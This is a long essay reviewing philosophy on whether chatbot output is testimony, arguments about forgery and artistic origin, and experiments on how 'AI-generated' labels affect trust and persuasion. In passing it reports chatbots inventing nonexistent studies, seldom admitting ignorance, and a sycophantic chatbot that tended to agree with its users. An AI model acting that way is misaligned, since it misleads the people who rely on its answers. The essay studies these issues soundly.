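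Boaz Miller and Freiman introduced the term "quasi-testimony" for machine statements that resemble testimony but lack some of its features. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, reject even that term for AI output because they think testimony makes sense only within human social norms, under which a doctor who misses a common disease deserves blame but a broken speedometer doesn't. Yet they mention a boy with chronic pain who saw 17 doctors and got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. Even if ChatGPT's answer wasn't testimony, that alone gave her no reason to ignore it.

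Freiman's *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) proposes a new category, "technology-based belief", for beliefs people form from a chatbot's answers, because two existing categories don't fit them. Instrument-based belief suits a thermometer, whose reading people interpret as a sign, but doesn't account for a chatbot answering in sentences. Testimony-based belief covers sentences but assumes a human speaker.

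Freiman counts an output as "AI-testimony" when it meets three conditions: it makes a claim, a system generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and it seems to the hearer like something a human would say. An answer in a chat window can meet all three. The same answer pasted into a blog seems to fail the second, because the blogger delivered it. Most AI-generated text that people come across without asking for it would therefore not be AI-testimony, which leaves open whether it is the testimony of whoever posted it.

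Iizuka (2024) argues in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that whether a chatbot is a testifier or an instrument depends on how the reader treats its output. Someone who asks for the 39th US president and simply believes the answer, "Jimmy Carter", is treating the chatbot as a testifier. Someone who interprets the output before forming a belief is treating it as an instrument, like a person who sees 1:55:06 on a clock and concludes only that it is nearly two.

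Iizuka also calculates how accurate a reader's beliefs can be if she is good at filtering a mediocre source. Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and the reader can tell true answers from false ones 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, she believes 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so about 93% of what she believes is true. If she could tell them apart only 60% of the time, she would believe 36 true answers and 16 false ones, and the figure would drop to about 69%. Iizuka warns that readers may filter AI output badly because they unconsciously treat the system as a person. A label might help by reminding them that the text is AI-generated.

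Mallory (2023) points out in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's words mean nothing according to most leading theories of meaning. Some theories require the right causal or social links between a speaker's words and what they refer to. Others require a speaker who intends to communicate something, or who follows conventions and could have done otherwise. Mallory argues that people still learn from chatbots through a kind of make-believe. They imagine that someone is speaking and use this to find out about the real world, just as a person can locate the town of Crotone by imagining Italy as a boot.

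Mallory meant this to apply only to the chatbots of the time and allowed that later systems might have intentions. The puzzle may not arise for published text. If a pharmacist pastes in "no more than eight tablets" because she wants readers to know that, the words express her intention.

DuVall's thesis and *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, both from 2026, also distinguish whether a model counts as a speaker from how useful it is as a source.

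### The argument that it is not testimony

TsviBT goes further and concludes that nobody should share AI-generated text as though a person had written it. The essay starts from the claim that the thought behind a text matters even when readers have the text itself, because how they should interpret it, and treat whoever published it, depends on that thought.

A commenter on the essay suggested a good test using two hypothetical posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify is a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The other contains veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses in the Vietnam War. If both turn out to be AI output, the number is as valuable as before, but the accounts are worthless. TsviBT's first step is therefore right about reports that depend on somebody having been there, but not about content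 that readers can fully check.

People also stake their reputation when they assert something. Others keep track of who is reliable about mathematics, for example, and who gives good advice about emotions. Someone who makes a false claim and then explains that it was only AI output is, in TsviBT's words, "lying in your accounting books", because the claim would have counted in their favour if it had been true.

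AI text can still have a reputation behind it, though the complaint about publishers is fair. Chatbots have brand names, and published error rates document some chatbots' records better than almost any human writer's. Companies can also be held legally responsible for what their chatbots say. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and it rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025, however, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a radio host's defamation case, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could be wrong. In Hinchman's terms, the airline had invited its customers to trust the chatbot, while OpenAI had been careful not to. A maker's reputation also rests on an enormous number of answers, so one wrong paracetamol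 dose probably harms its reputation less than it would harm a local pharmacist's.

TsviBT's third step is that readers can question an author, as a lawyer cross-examines a witness. They can ask for examples, find out what the author is unsure of and trace a claim back to its source. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice of dishonesty, it matters whether they both heard it from Eve. Hinchman, too, counts the ability to give reasons as a sign that a speaker is reliable.

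AI systems answer follow-up questions, often more patiently than people, and those that search the web can name their sources. But a blog reader usually can't access the conversation that produced the text. She can ask the same model about it, but without the original prompt and context, the model may construct a plausible defence instead of reporting how the text was produced. Human authors do this too. The publisher could fix much of this by sharing the whole conversation. TsviBT asks publishers to share just the prompt, but a commenter pointed out that after a long exchange, the prompt alone wouldn't let anyone reproduce the result.

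Some of the essay's claims about the models of 2025 are out of date. TsviBT wrote that there is no mind behind the text that will correct itself, run experiments or gain relevant new information. When a commenter replied at the time that GPT-5 already wrote code, corrected itself and looked things up, TsviBT answered that the investigations that matter are those that create new concepts. That narrower claim concerns originality, so it gives readers no reason to doubt a dose given in AI-generated text. The original claim no longer holds, since all five systems in the *TheoPhysEval* physics test could search the web and run code. TsviBT also complained that chatbots seldom admit ignorance. By autumn 2026, that complaint applied much more to GPT-6.2 Astra than to Gemini 4 Argon.

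As a fallback, TsviBT argues in the essay that even if models are or become genuine minds, their text "is not your testimony". One commenter compared publishing it to hiring a ghostwriter, which raises nearly the same problem of taking responsibility for someone else's words. But the comparison can also count against TsviBT. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's figures is still answerable for them, and on Moran's account the statement is hers because she freely takes responsibility for it, whether or not she wrote it.

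The fallback is more convincing when the publisher hasn't checked the text. TsviBT argues that people shouldn't post a surprising claim they haven't investigated, and that people who have investigated it could write something better themselves. The first point is good advice, though the second is doubtful for people who know their subject but write badly or are writing in a foreign language. TsviBT also concedes that the objection weakens the more someone changes the text.

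### Impressions of the writer

TsviBT's claim that word choice reveals how a writer thinks, and that AI text hides this, is better supported. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related effect in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK each gave their opinion on three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the participants edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion.

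The writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, usually very slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they preferred it because they thought it expressed their opinion better. A separate group of 10,017 readers, who didn't know AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs and their writers. The table compares some of the changes in these ratings with how acceptable the writers said such changes would be, both on scales from 0 to 100.

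| With AI help, readers found | Change in rating | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| the paragraph more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| the paragraph clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| the paragraph more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| the writer's opinion more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were more confident, less angry and better educated. Writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained fewer than three. When the model worked from the writer's full paragraph, the distortions were still about half as large, so AI-edited text can also mislead readers about its author.

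In a follow-up with 669 people, writers who saw a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme edited no more often than those who didn't, and liked the AI version just as much. Röttger and colleagues cut the exaggeration by 55% by generating several paragraphs and automatically selecting the one likely to distort the writer's position least. Writers then preferred the AI version 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because the selected paragraphs also made them sound less clear and confident.

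AI assistance distorted readers' impressions of writers, and this affected what readers did. In one experiment, 802 people each had 20p per round and chose how much to send to a paragraph's author, who received triple that amount and could return some of it. They sent an average of 1.56p more to AI-assisted authors than to unassisted ones. The gap was 2.49p where the distortion was large and 0.58p where it was small. Both kinds of paragraph came from the same pool of writers, so the readers were most likely responding to the prose. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, the AI paragraphs were also more persuasive, but only where the distortion was large.

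The writers had little at stake and might edit a job application more carefully. The study also covers only British political opinions and models from mid-2025. Still, it suggests that labelling a paragraph as AI-assisted gives readers reason to discount how confident or educated its author sounds, even if they have no reason to doubt its facts.

### Three ways to publish

Suppose the owner of a health blog asks a chatbot for a paragraph on paracetamol and publishes it under his own name without reading it. He is answerable for the dose it gives, because his name invites readers to trust him. But he has done nothing to make the dose likely to be right and couldn't give reasons for it, which Hinchman would call an abuse of telling. His readers are relying on the chatbot without knowing it. If he adds "written by AI, not checked", he stops inviting them to trust him about the dose. He then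 vouches only for where the paragraph came from, and nobody vouches for the dose unless the chatbot's maker does.

A pharmacist who publishes the same paragraph after checking every claim against official guidance does vouch for the dose. Readers can take their complaints to her, and she has her reasons ready. That the chatbot chose the words matters little to someone who wants to know how many tablets are safe. (EU law makes a similar allowance, exempting some reviewed text from its disclosure rules if somebody takes editorial responsibility.)

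Her check can still miss things. The original paragraph would pass because every sentence in it is accurate, even though it omits the caution about low body weight. To vouch for it as advice, she also has to ask what a patient would need to know. If the chatbot has added "I often see patients who get this wrong", no guidance can confirm it. Only she knows whether it is true, but people in the writing study readily approved paragraphs that overstated their own opinions. One LessWrong author used Claude to help write a popular post that mentioned the author's teenage years online, and avoided this kind of doubt by also publishing the draft from before Claude's involvement. A commenter could confirm that the personal passages were already in it.

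In the third case, the pharmacist writes her advice in Polish and has an AI system translate it into English. The advice is her testimony. If she reads English well enough to compare the two versions, she can vouch for the translation too. Otherwise, her English readers depend on her for the medical advice and on the system for the translation. If 99% of her dosing statements are right and the system translates 98% of them faithfully, about 97% of the English statements will be both right and faithful. The remaining errors can be serious. For example, the system could translate "at least four hours between doses" as "at most four hours", which would reverse her advice even though she made no mistake.

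A bare "AI-generated" label would mislead readers here, because it suggests that no pharmacist was involved. "Written by a pharmacist, translated by AI" would show them which part she vouches for. If she also published the Polish original, a reader who knew both languages could check the four-hour gap against her own words.

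## What the philosophy of forgery shows about origin and value

A name on a leaflet shows readers whom to hold responsible for the advice, but a name on a painting can also change how good people think the painting is. In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* as a newly discovered work by Vermeer, the seventeenth-century Dutch painter. Abraham Bredius, an authority on Dutch painting, called it Vermeer's masterpiece and "every inch a Vermeer". It was actually painted by Han van Meegeren, a living Dutchman whose own pictures critics had dismissed.

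*Artistic Crimes* (Dutton, 1979) says that Van Meegeren planned to win the critics' praise and then humiliate them by confessing. He painted on old canvases with badger-hair brushes, ground his own lapis lazuli and found a way to crack the surface convincingly. *Mieux que l'original* (Keazor, 2013) adds that Van Meegeren chose Vermeer partly because historians believed that Vermeer had painted religious pictures, since lost, during a little-known period of his career. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Van Meegeren also read the leading critics' academic work and painted what they expected to find.

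The first forgery made so much money that Van Meegeren kept quiet and painted more. After the war, one of his fake Vermeers turned up in the collection of the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and the Dutch authorities arrested Van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He then confessed that he had painted it. Some critics refused to believe him for years, but scientists later confirmed his story by measuring lead and radium isotopes in the paint.

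*Emmaus* looked the same after the confession, yet people stopped considering it a masterpiece. The writer Arthur Koestler thought this kind of reaction made no sense. In his view, someone who would pay a fortune for an original but has no interest in a copy they can't tell from it is either confused or a snob.

### Originality and the trained eye

The philosopher Alfred Lessing largely agreed with Koestler. He argued in 1965 that a picture's aesthetic value depends on how it looks, and that exposing a forgery doesn't change how it looks, so being a forgery is not an aesthetic fault. A forgery does lack originality, which Lessing judged by what an artist or school added to the art of their time. Vermeer's way of painting was new in the 1660s but added nothing to the art of the 1930s.

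Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, objects that this doesn't pick out forgeries. If Braque had sold his Cubist paintings as Picasso's, they would have been forgeries in an up-to-date style. Some contemporary artists also openly imitate old styles to make a point about art, without forging anything.

Nelson Goodman rejected Lessing's starting point in 1968. He imagined looking at two pictures that he couldn't tell apart, although he knew from laboratory tests that the left one was the original and the right one a forgery. He argued that this knowledge makes an aesthetic difference straight away, for three reasons:

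1. It is evidence that there may be a visible difference he could learn to see.
2. It makes looking at the pictures now a form of training for seeing that difference.
3. It therefore changes how he should look at them now.

Goodman argued that a viewer who knows about the forgery should look harder, and for different things, but he didn't claim that the forgery was worse.

Van Meegeren's career supports Goodman. *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (Allesøe, 2018) sets out Goodman's explanation of why ordinary gallery visitors can now easily spot a Van Meegeren when the best experts of the 1930s could not. The experts compared each new picture with the accepted Vermeers, which came to include the forgeries they had already accepted. Dutton thinks the later forgeries looked less and less like Vermeer, but so gradually that each made the next seem plausible. He calls some of the last ones "poor van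 Meegerens and execrable Vermeers". Van Meegeren's confession let people separate his forgeries from the real Vermeers, and the differences between them then became obvious.

*Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* uses an example from Kendall Walton to explain how knowledge could change the look of a picture before the viewer has learned to see any difference. Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but stick out from the wall to different degrees. Picasso's flat canvas seems violent to us, but it might seem cold or lifeless to people used to bulging versions.

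The same essay also gives probably the strongest reply to Goodman. A thought can change an experience without revealing anything about its object. For example, a comedian can get an audience to hear silly English sentences in an Italian aria, but the audience learns nothing about the aria. Goodman can say that knowing about a forgery is different, because it helps people learn to tell the pictures apart. But then his argument fails for two pictures so alike that nobody could *ever* learn to tell them apart.

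Goodman correctly answered that nobody can establish just by looking that two pictures are perfect doubles, but a critic can accept this and still hold that perfect doubles would not differ aesthetically. So the essay defends Goodman's conclusion on other grounds. It proposes that the right way to see a painting is the way that fits what the painting is. A groundbreaking picture and its double could then differ aesthetically, because only one broke new ground. The essay acknowledges that it hasn't proved that people can see originality in a picture in the required sense. The critic's reply does not affect Goodman's account of Van Meegeren, because Van Meegeren's fake Vermeers were new compositions that people did learn to recognise.

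### What the artist did

Dutton's own answer starts with an example about a piano recording. Smith is thrilled by the speed and accuracy of a pianist playing Liszt. Jones then tells him the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the sound is the same, and Dutton thinks he is right to be disappointed.

He argues that every work of art is the result of a performance, even a painting that has hung in a museum for centuries. Judging a performance means knowing what the artist was trying to do and under what limits. Fifteenth-century Italian painters, for example, had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to combine. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi used the cloak to cover the robe completely. Someone who doesn't know the rule can enjoy the colours but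 will miss what the painters achieved. A forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved, so people who admire it are admiring something that didn't happen.

On this view, the artist's name matters less than one might expect. Dutton thinks that if some decent stanzas by Keats turned out to be Shelley's, no one would need to think very differently of them. But a musician who promises an improvisation and plays a piece he composed beforehand misrepresents his achievement, even though all the music is his own.

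Irvin objects that a greater struggle doesn't necessarily produce a better picture. She imagines a painter with failing eyesight who works through a magnifying glass and has to remember the parts she can't see. If two areas of her painting clash in style, her eyesight explains the clash, but the clash is still a flaw. This seems right, and it suggests that some of what Dutton calls artistic value is admiration for the artist.

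Others defend forgeries more directly. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley couldn't see how two objects that look the same to the naked eye could differ greatly in aesthetic value. Hyde (2025) goes further in *Forging artistic value*, arguing that forgeries have the same aesthetic value as originals and can also have artistic value, partly in the ways that originals do and partly *as forgeries*, for how accurately they represent what they imitate. That last kind of value fits Dutton's theory, since nobody can admire a picture as an accurate forgery without knowing that it is one. Dutton himself thought Van Meegeren's achievement "far from negligible", though not the same kind of achievement as Vermeer's.

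### Dutton's question and AI art

Dutton's basic question is what the artist has done. Cross asks this question in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* about *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won Jason Allen first place and $300 in the amateur digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Allen had made it with Midjourney, an AI image generator, and when this came out, many people accused him of deception. The judges hadn't known that the work was made with AI, but Allen had signed it "Jason M Allen via Midjourney" and broken no rule, and the judges said they would have given him the prize anyway.

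Under Dutton's theory, Allen would have misrepresented an achievement, as a forger does, if he had let people think he painted the image himself. An accurate description removes that problem. Dutton expected something similar in music, where listeners would one day accept sped-up recordings and praise the engineers for them. He had no objection, as long as listeners knew what they were hearing.

An "AI-generated" label alone wouldn't be accurate enough, though, because it leaves out what Allen did. He spent hours refining his prompt, chose among the results, edited the image in other software and had it printed on canvas. The significance of his contribution is debatable. The US Copyright Office refused to register the work in 2023 because it considered the prompt his only contribution to the Midjourney image.

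Cross thinks that judging such works by the finished image and the artist's share in making it, as people usually do, overlooks some of what AI artists do. Some use prompts to explore how a system represents the world, and their images record that exploration. Sofia Crespo asked an image generator for pictures of endangered species. Her image of the Taurus gudgeon, a small freshwater fish from Turkey, doesn't look like a fish at all, because there are hardly any pictures of the species online for the system to learn from. As art, the image makes a point about which animals people bother to photograph, but it wouldn't help anyone identify a fish.

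### Damage to other judgements

Lessing and Dutton think the problem with a forgery is mainly in the forged work, but Irvin thinks the worse damage is to people's judgement of *other* works. There are no fixed rules for judging art, so people learn by relying on critics and on artists they already have reason to admire. If they admire Vermeer and find an unfamiliar feature in one of his paintings, they reasonably suspect that the feature has some merit and start looking for it in other works. A successful forgery misdirects this trust because people credit the forger's habits to the master.

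The people in *Emmaus* have deep-set, hollow eyes, which Irvin finds more typical of photographs of 1930s celebrities than of Vermeer. Critics in the 1930s liked that look, which helped the painting succeed, and the attribution to Vermeer then gave the look a false but distinguished history. Van Meegeren also forged Hals and de Hooch, so all three painters would have seemed to share features that were really his.

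Taking the forgeries down doesn't undo this, because people may not remember which of their ideas came from them. Irvin therefore recommends studying known forgeries alongside the originals to find out exactly what went wrong. She also points out that the forgeries that go undetected the longest may do less harm than expected, since forgers often escape detection by adding very little of their own.

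Irvin notes that even Beardsley and Michael Wreen, who thought forgery makes no difference to a work's own value, allowed that forgeries can spoil people's training in how to look at art.

### From appreciation to belief

In 2009 the Library of Congress displayed the original draft of the Gettysburg Address, Abraham Lincoln's Civil War speech, and people queued to see it. When the library displayed an identical-looking copy, there was no queue. Windsor discusses this case in *There is no aesthetic experience of the genuine* and argues that being genuine isn't valuable in itself, since rubbish can be genuine too. Calling the draft genuine just means someone has identified it correctly. People value it because Lincoln wrote on that sheet of paper.

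But a visitor who only wanted to know what the draft said could have read the copy. The copy's origin would matter to that visitor only in whether someone had copied the words correctly. We can sort the arguments about forgery in a similar way, by asking which ones still apply to a reader who only wants to know if a text is true.

Allesøe repeats an old complaint about Goodman's argument, that the difference he describes interests an archivist more than an art lover. This is hardly a drawback for someone reading about medicines. Goodman might not have minded the complaint either, because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), he regarded aesthetics as a branch of epistemology, the study of knowledge.

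For a factual text, his point becomes a reason to check for the faults typical of its source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 health articles are sound, whether people or a chatbot wrote them. Learning that the chatbot wrote one should then leave a reader's confidence at 80%. But suppose the two sources make different kinds of mistakes. Among the chatbot's articles, 15 of the 20 unsound ones and 2 of the 80 sound ones cite a study that doesn't exist. Among people's articles, only 1 of the 20 unsound ones does, and none of the sound ones do.

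| | Chatbot's article | Person's article |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before checking the references | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence if every cited study exists | 94% | 81% |
| Chance that the check finds an invented study | 17% | 1% |

The references in the chatbot's article are well worth looking up, while checking those in the person's article is nearly pointless, even though both articles initially deserved the same confidence. Origin can therefore affect what a reader should check even when it doesn't directly affect what she should believe.

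She has to know what the typical faults are, and they change. Hands with too many fingers used to be a common sign of an AI-generated image, but Cross expects such oddities to disappear as the systems improve. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Some reviewers who suspected AI gave concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or chatbot replies pasted into the text. Others seemed to use "AI-generated" simply as an insult for shallow writing, so their reviews would mislead someone learning to spot AI text.

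The objection about perfect doubles is less of a problem for factual texts. If two paragraphs are identical word for word, studying them more closely will never show which one a chatbot wrote. But a reader who wants to know whether they are true can check them against another source, such as the leaflet in the box.

Irvin's argument also applies to AI-generated content, as a reason to record where content came from. Suppose a trainee pharmacist collects 20 paracetamol leaflets to learn what a good one contains. Fourteen are from health services, and all mention that people of low body weight may need a smaller dose. The other six are unchecked chatbot output and leave this out. If she assumes all 20 are from health services, she will conclude that 30% of good leaflets omit the warning, and she won't be worried when the next one does.

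If she later hears that some of her leaflets were AI-generated but has no record of which, she is in the same position as the Vermeer experts before the confession. With a record, she can remove the six and see that a missing warning is a bad sign. But the record has to be trustworthy. Irvin mentions a forger whose accomplice bound false pages into old exhibition catalogues in an art library, so that anyone who looked up the paintings would find a history for them.

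*Art or Forgery?* points out that people sometimes treat the artistry of a work as evidence that a particular master made it. If they then admire the work more because the master made it, they have counted the artistry twice. It is easy to make the same mistake with text. A reader who decides that an article is too well written to be AI-generated, and then trusts it more because she thinks a person wrote it, has counted the good writing twice.

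Dutton's argument mostly doesn't apply to AI-generated text. A writer's achievement matters when a reader is judging the writer, as with the job applicant's cover letter, but it rarely affects whether a claim is true. If a physics student hands in a solution by GPT-6 Astra as her own, she has misrepresented her achievement in the way Dutton describes, but the solution is probably still correct.

The exceptions are cases where the performance is part of the evidence. Careful writing can be a sign that a person knows the subject, but it is hardly a sign that a chatbot does. A sailor's account of crossing the Atlantic alone is worthless as a report if a chatbot invented it.

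### Why a lower rating is not a lower probability

People think less of pictures they believe to be AI-generated. Dibia describes an experiment with 565 participants in which people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated" rather than "human-created". Since the paintings were the same, the label must have caused the difference. But people can dislike the label without disliking the work itself. In a poetry study that Dibia also cites, readers couldn't reliably tell which poems were AI-generated, and they rated those poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty.

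Koestler would presumably call the lower ratings snobbery, but Dutton could defend at least some of them. A painting's novelty depends on who made it and when, and its meaning may depend on whether anyone meant something by it. The lower ratings for beauty are harder to justify, unless beauty also depends on more than what people can see.

None of this shows that people should trust a factual text less because it has the same label. The participants rated beauty or meaning, not truth, and many paintings make no claim that could be false. Their ratings don't measure how much people believe factual texts with that label or how often those texts are wrong.

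The more admirable source can even be the less reliable one. Someone who multiplies two eight-digit numbers in her head has done something remarkable, and a pocket calculator that does the same has not. But if their answers differ, the calculator's is more likely to be right.

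## How labels change belief in the labelled content

Researchers have tested whether people believe headlines and health posts less when a label says they came from AI. The results vary, partly because the studies measured different reactions. A recent systematic review of research on news, *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, found only ten studies of disclosure, and few of them separated the effect of the label from the effect of other information about who wrote the story. That is too little evidence for a reliable average, so the details of individual experiments matter.

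### Headlines that readers assume nobody checked

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes two early experiments on these labels. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. For each story, participants saw either the original headline or one that ChatGPT had written from the same article. Depending on the group, a label saying that AI had generated the headline appeared on all the ChatGPT headlines, on half of them, on half of the ChatGPT headlines and half of the originals, or on none. Some participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 6, and others rated how likely they were to share it.

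Labelling AI-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by about 0.2 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and for human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. This effect was small compared with that of the content. Participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.3 points above false ones, a difference about six times as large. Labelling a headline as false lowered ratings by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for labelling it as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions slightly more accurate than the originals, so the label did little more than cancel that advantage.

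Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment, with 3,003 American and British participants, to find out why the label had an effect. They gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated". One group read that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. Another read that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings in the third group, and by about the same amount among people who got no definition. It had no significant effect in the other two groups. People who see a label without a definition therefore seem to assume that the whole process was automatic. But the differences were only about a tenth of a point, and the pattern was less clear among the Americans than among the British.

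Both experiments recruited participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, but a similar drop appeared in a more representative sample. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits from randomly chosen addresses. In mid-2024, they all read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work). For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered rated accuracy by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range.

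Unfamiliarity with generative AI may explain part of that drop. About half the people asked had heard little or nothing about it. A random half of the sample first read a short, neutral explanation of the technology, which mentioned that news sites had started using it. The implied drop among them was only about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 for everyone else. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the drop larger. If familiarity weakens the reaction, the figures from 2023 and 2024 may overstate how people respond now.

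### Rated accuracy and persuasion

The label in the British study also made people slightly less interested in learning more about basic income, but it had no detectable effect on whether they supported it. The article may have persuaded people just as much even though they trusted it less, but the study can't confirm this because everyone read an article, so there was no group to show what people would have thought without one. If the article changed few minds even without a label, the label could not have made it much less persuasive.

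*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring opinions before and after reading. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans how far they agreed with one of four proposals, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They chose proposals that are not widely discussed so that people would be open to persuasion. Participants then read a message of about 100 words in favour of the proposal and gave their opinion again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one group that the message came from an expert AI model, told another that it came from a policy expert, and told the third nothing about the author. All the scales below run from 0 to 100.

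| What participants learned about the author | Rise in support | Rated accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert AI model | 9.4 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| A human policy expert | 10.7 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| Nothing | 9.4 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, even though nearly everyone in the first group believed AI had written the message. The only exception the researchers found was that the message moved older participants about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

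Rated accuracy didn't fall in this study either, which conflicts with the British result. The word "expert" may have offset any doubt that the word "AI" raised, but Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of the two words. Readers don't get that reassurance from a website that labels content only as "AI-generated".

The study detected no effect on persuasion, but its margin of error allows for the AI label having reduced the rise in support by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, almost a fifth of the message's effect. If persuasion falls in proportion to rated accuracy, a label that cut rated accuracy by 4% would reduce a 9.4-point rise in support to about 9.0 points. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a three-point difference, so they would almost certainly have missed one of 0.4 points. A small drop in rated accuracy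 is therefore compatible with no apparent change in persuasion, even if people are perfectly consistent.

The two measures might also really differ, because a rating of accuracy is about the text, while support for a policy is about the policy and depends on people's values and what they already thought. One message put the annual market value of an average college football player at $178,000. A reader could doubt that figure because a chatbot supplied it, and still be persuaded that players deserve a share of the money they bring in. She can judge that claim for herself, so who wrote it hardly matters. In this case, it is reasonable for her to be as persuaded as she would have been without the label.

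A rating may also exaggerate how much a label changed someone's mind. The question "How accurate is this?" comes straight after the label and invites the participant to use it, whereas people reading at home may never ask themselves the question. Other studies have found labels affecting what people say about a source more than what they do:

- *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on misleading AI images lowered belief in them, but that an "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post.
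- In *From AI labels to trust*, labels made AI videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust in them. A lower authenticity rating may mean only that people had read the label.
- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. Telling people that it was AI made no difference to how they saw it. An explicit warning that it was sycophantic lowered their trust slightly, but had little effect on how far its advice influenced them.

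*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of to a person. Researchers sometimes treat such ratings as a measure of persuasion, but people can call an argument weak and still change their minds after reading it. Comparing their beliefs before and after reading is a better way to find out whether they did.

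### Telling true from false

Labels could do some good even if they lowered trust on average, as long as they lowered it mainly for false content. Researchers use *discernment* to mean how much more people believe true items than false ones. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, labels had similar effects on true and false headlines, so discernment stayed roughly the same. In two later experiments, discernment fell.

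In a Chinese study, *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) used GPT-4 to write eight posts about food safety and disease in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were correct and four repeated rumours that scientists had debunked. Each of the 433 participants read all eight, some with a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI" and some without it. They rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

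The notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.7. Correct posts scored 0.8 points higher than false ones without the notice, but very slightly lower with it. Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a correct post that has to explain something. They add that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western audiences do.

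That may be right, but the explanation has to account for one label having opposite effects on posts that looked alike. More simply, people may have paid less attention to the content after seeing the label, and so given all the labelled posts similar, fairly favourable ratings. The result may also depend on the particular posts. There were only two false ones on each topic, and the rise for the food posts was about one point among people with average attitudes to AI, which suggests a much smaller rise for the disease posts. The data are from spring 2024. Until someone repeats the experiment with more posts, its result is better treated as a sign of what can go wrong than as an estimate of what labels usually do.

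The other experiment was about images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each post combined a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made picture. One group saw no labels. The others saw "AI-Generated" labels in the corner of pictures, applied either always correctly or with some mistakes.

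When false claims came with AI-generated pictures, people rejected 85% of them if the pictures were labelled and 82% if they weren't. But people were also less willing to believe true claims when the pictures were labelled. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, although it only described how the picture was made. A news report with an AI-generated illustration can still be about a real flood, for example.

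To measure discernment, the researchers used a quantity called sensitivity. If H is the share of true claims that a person believes and F is the share of false claims that the person believes, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a sensitivity of zero. The advantage of this measure is that it separates the ability to tell claims apart from a general tendency to say "false". Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with the average level of caution in this study, that is the difference between believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and believing 40% and 25%. The decline only just reached statistical significance, and some of it came from pictures without labels.

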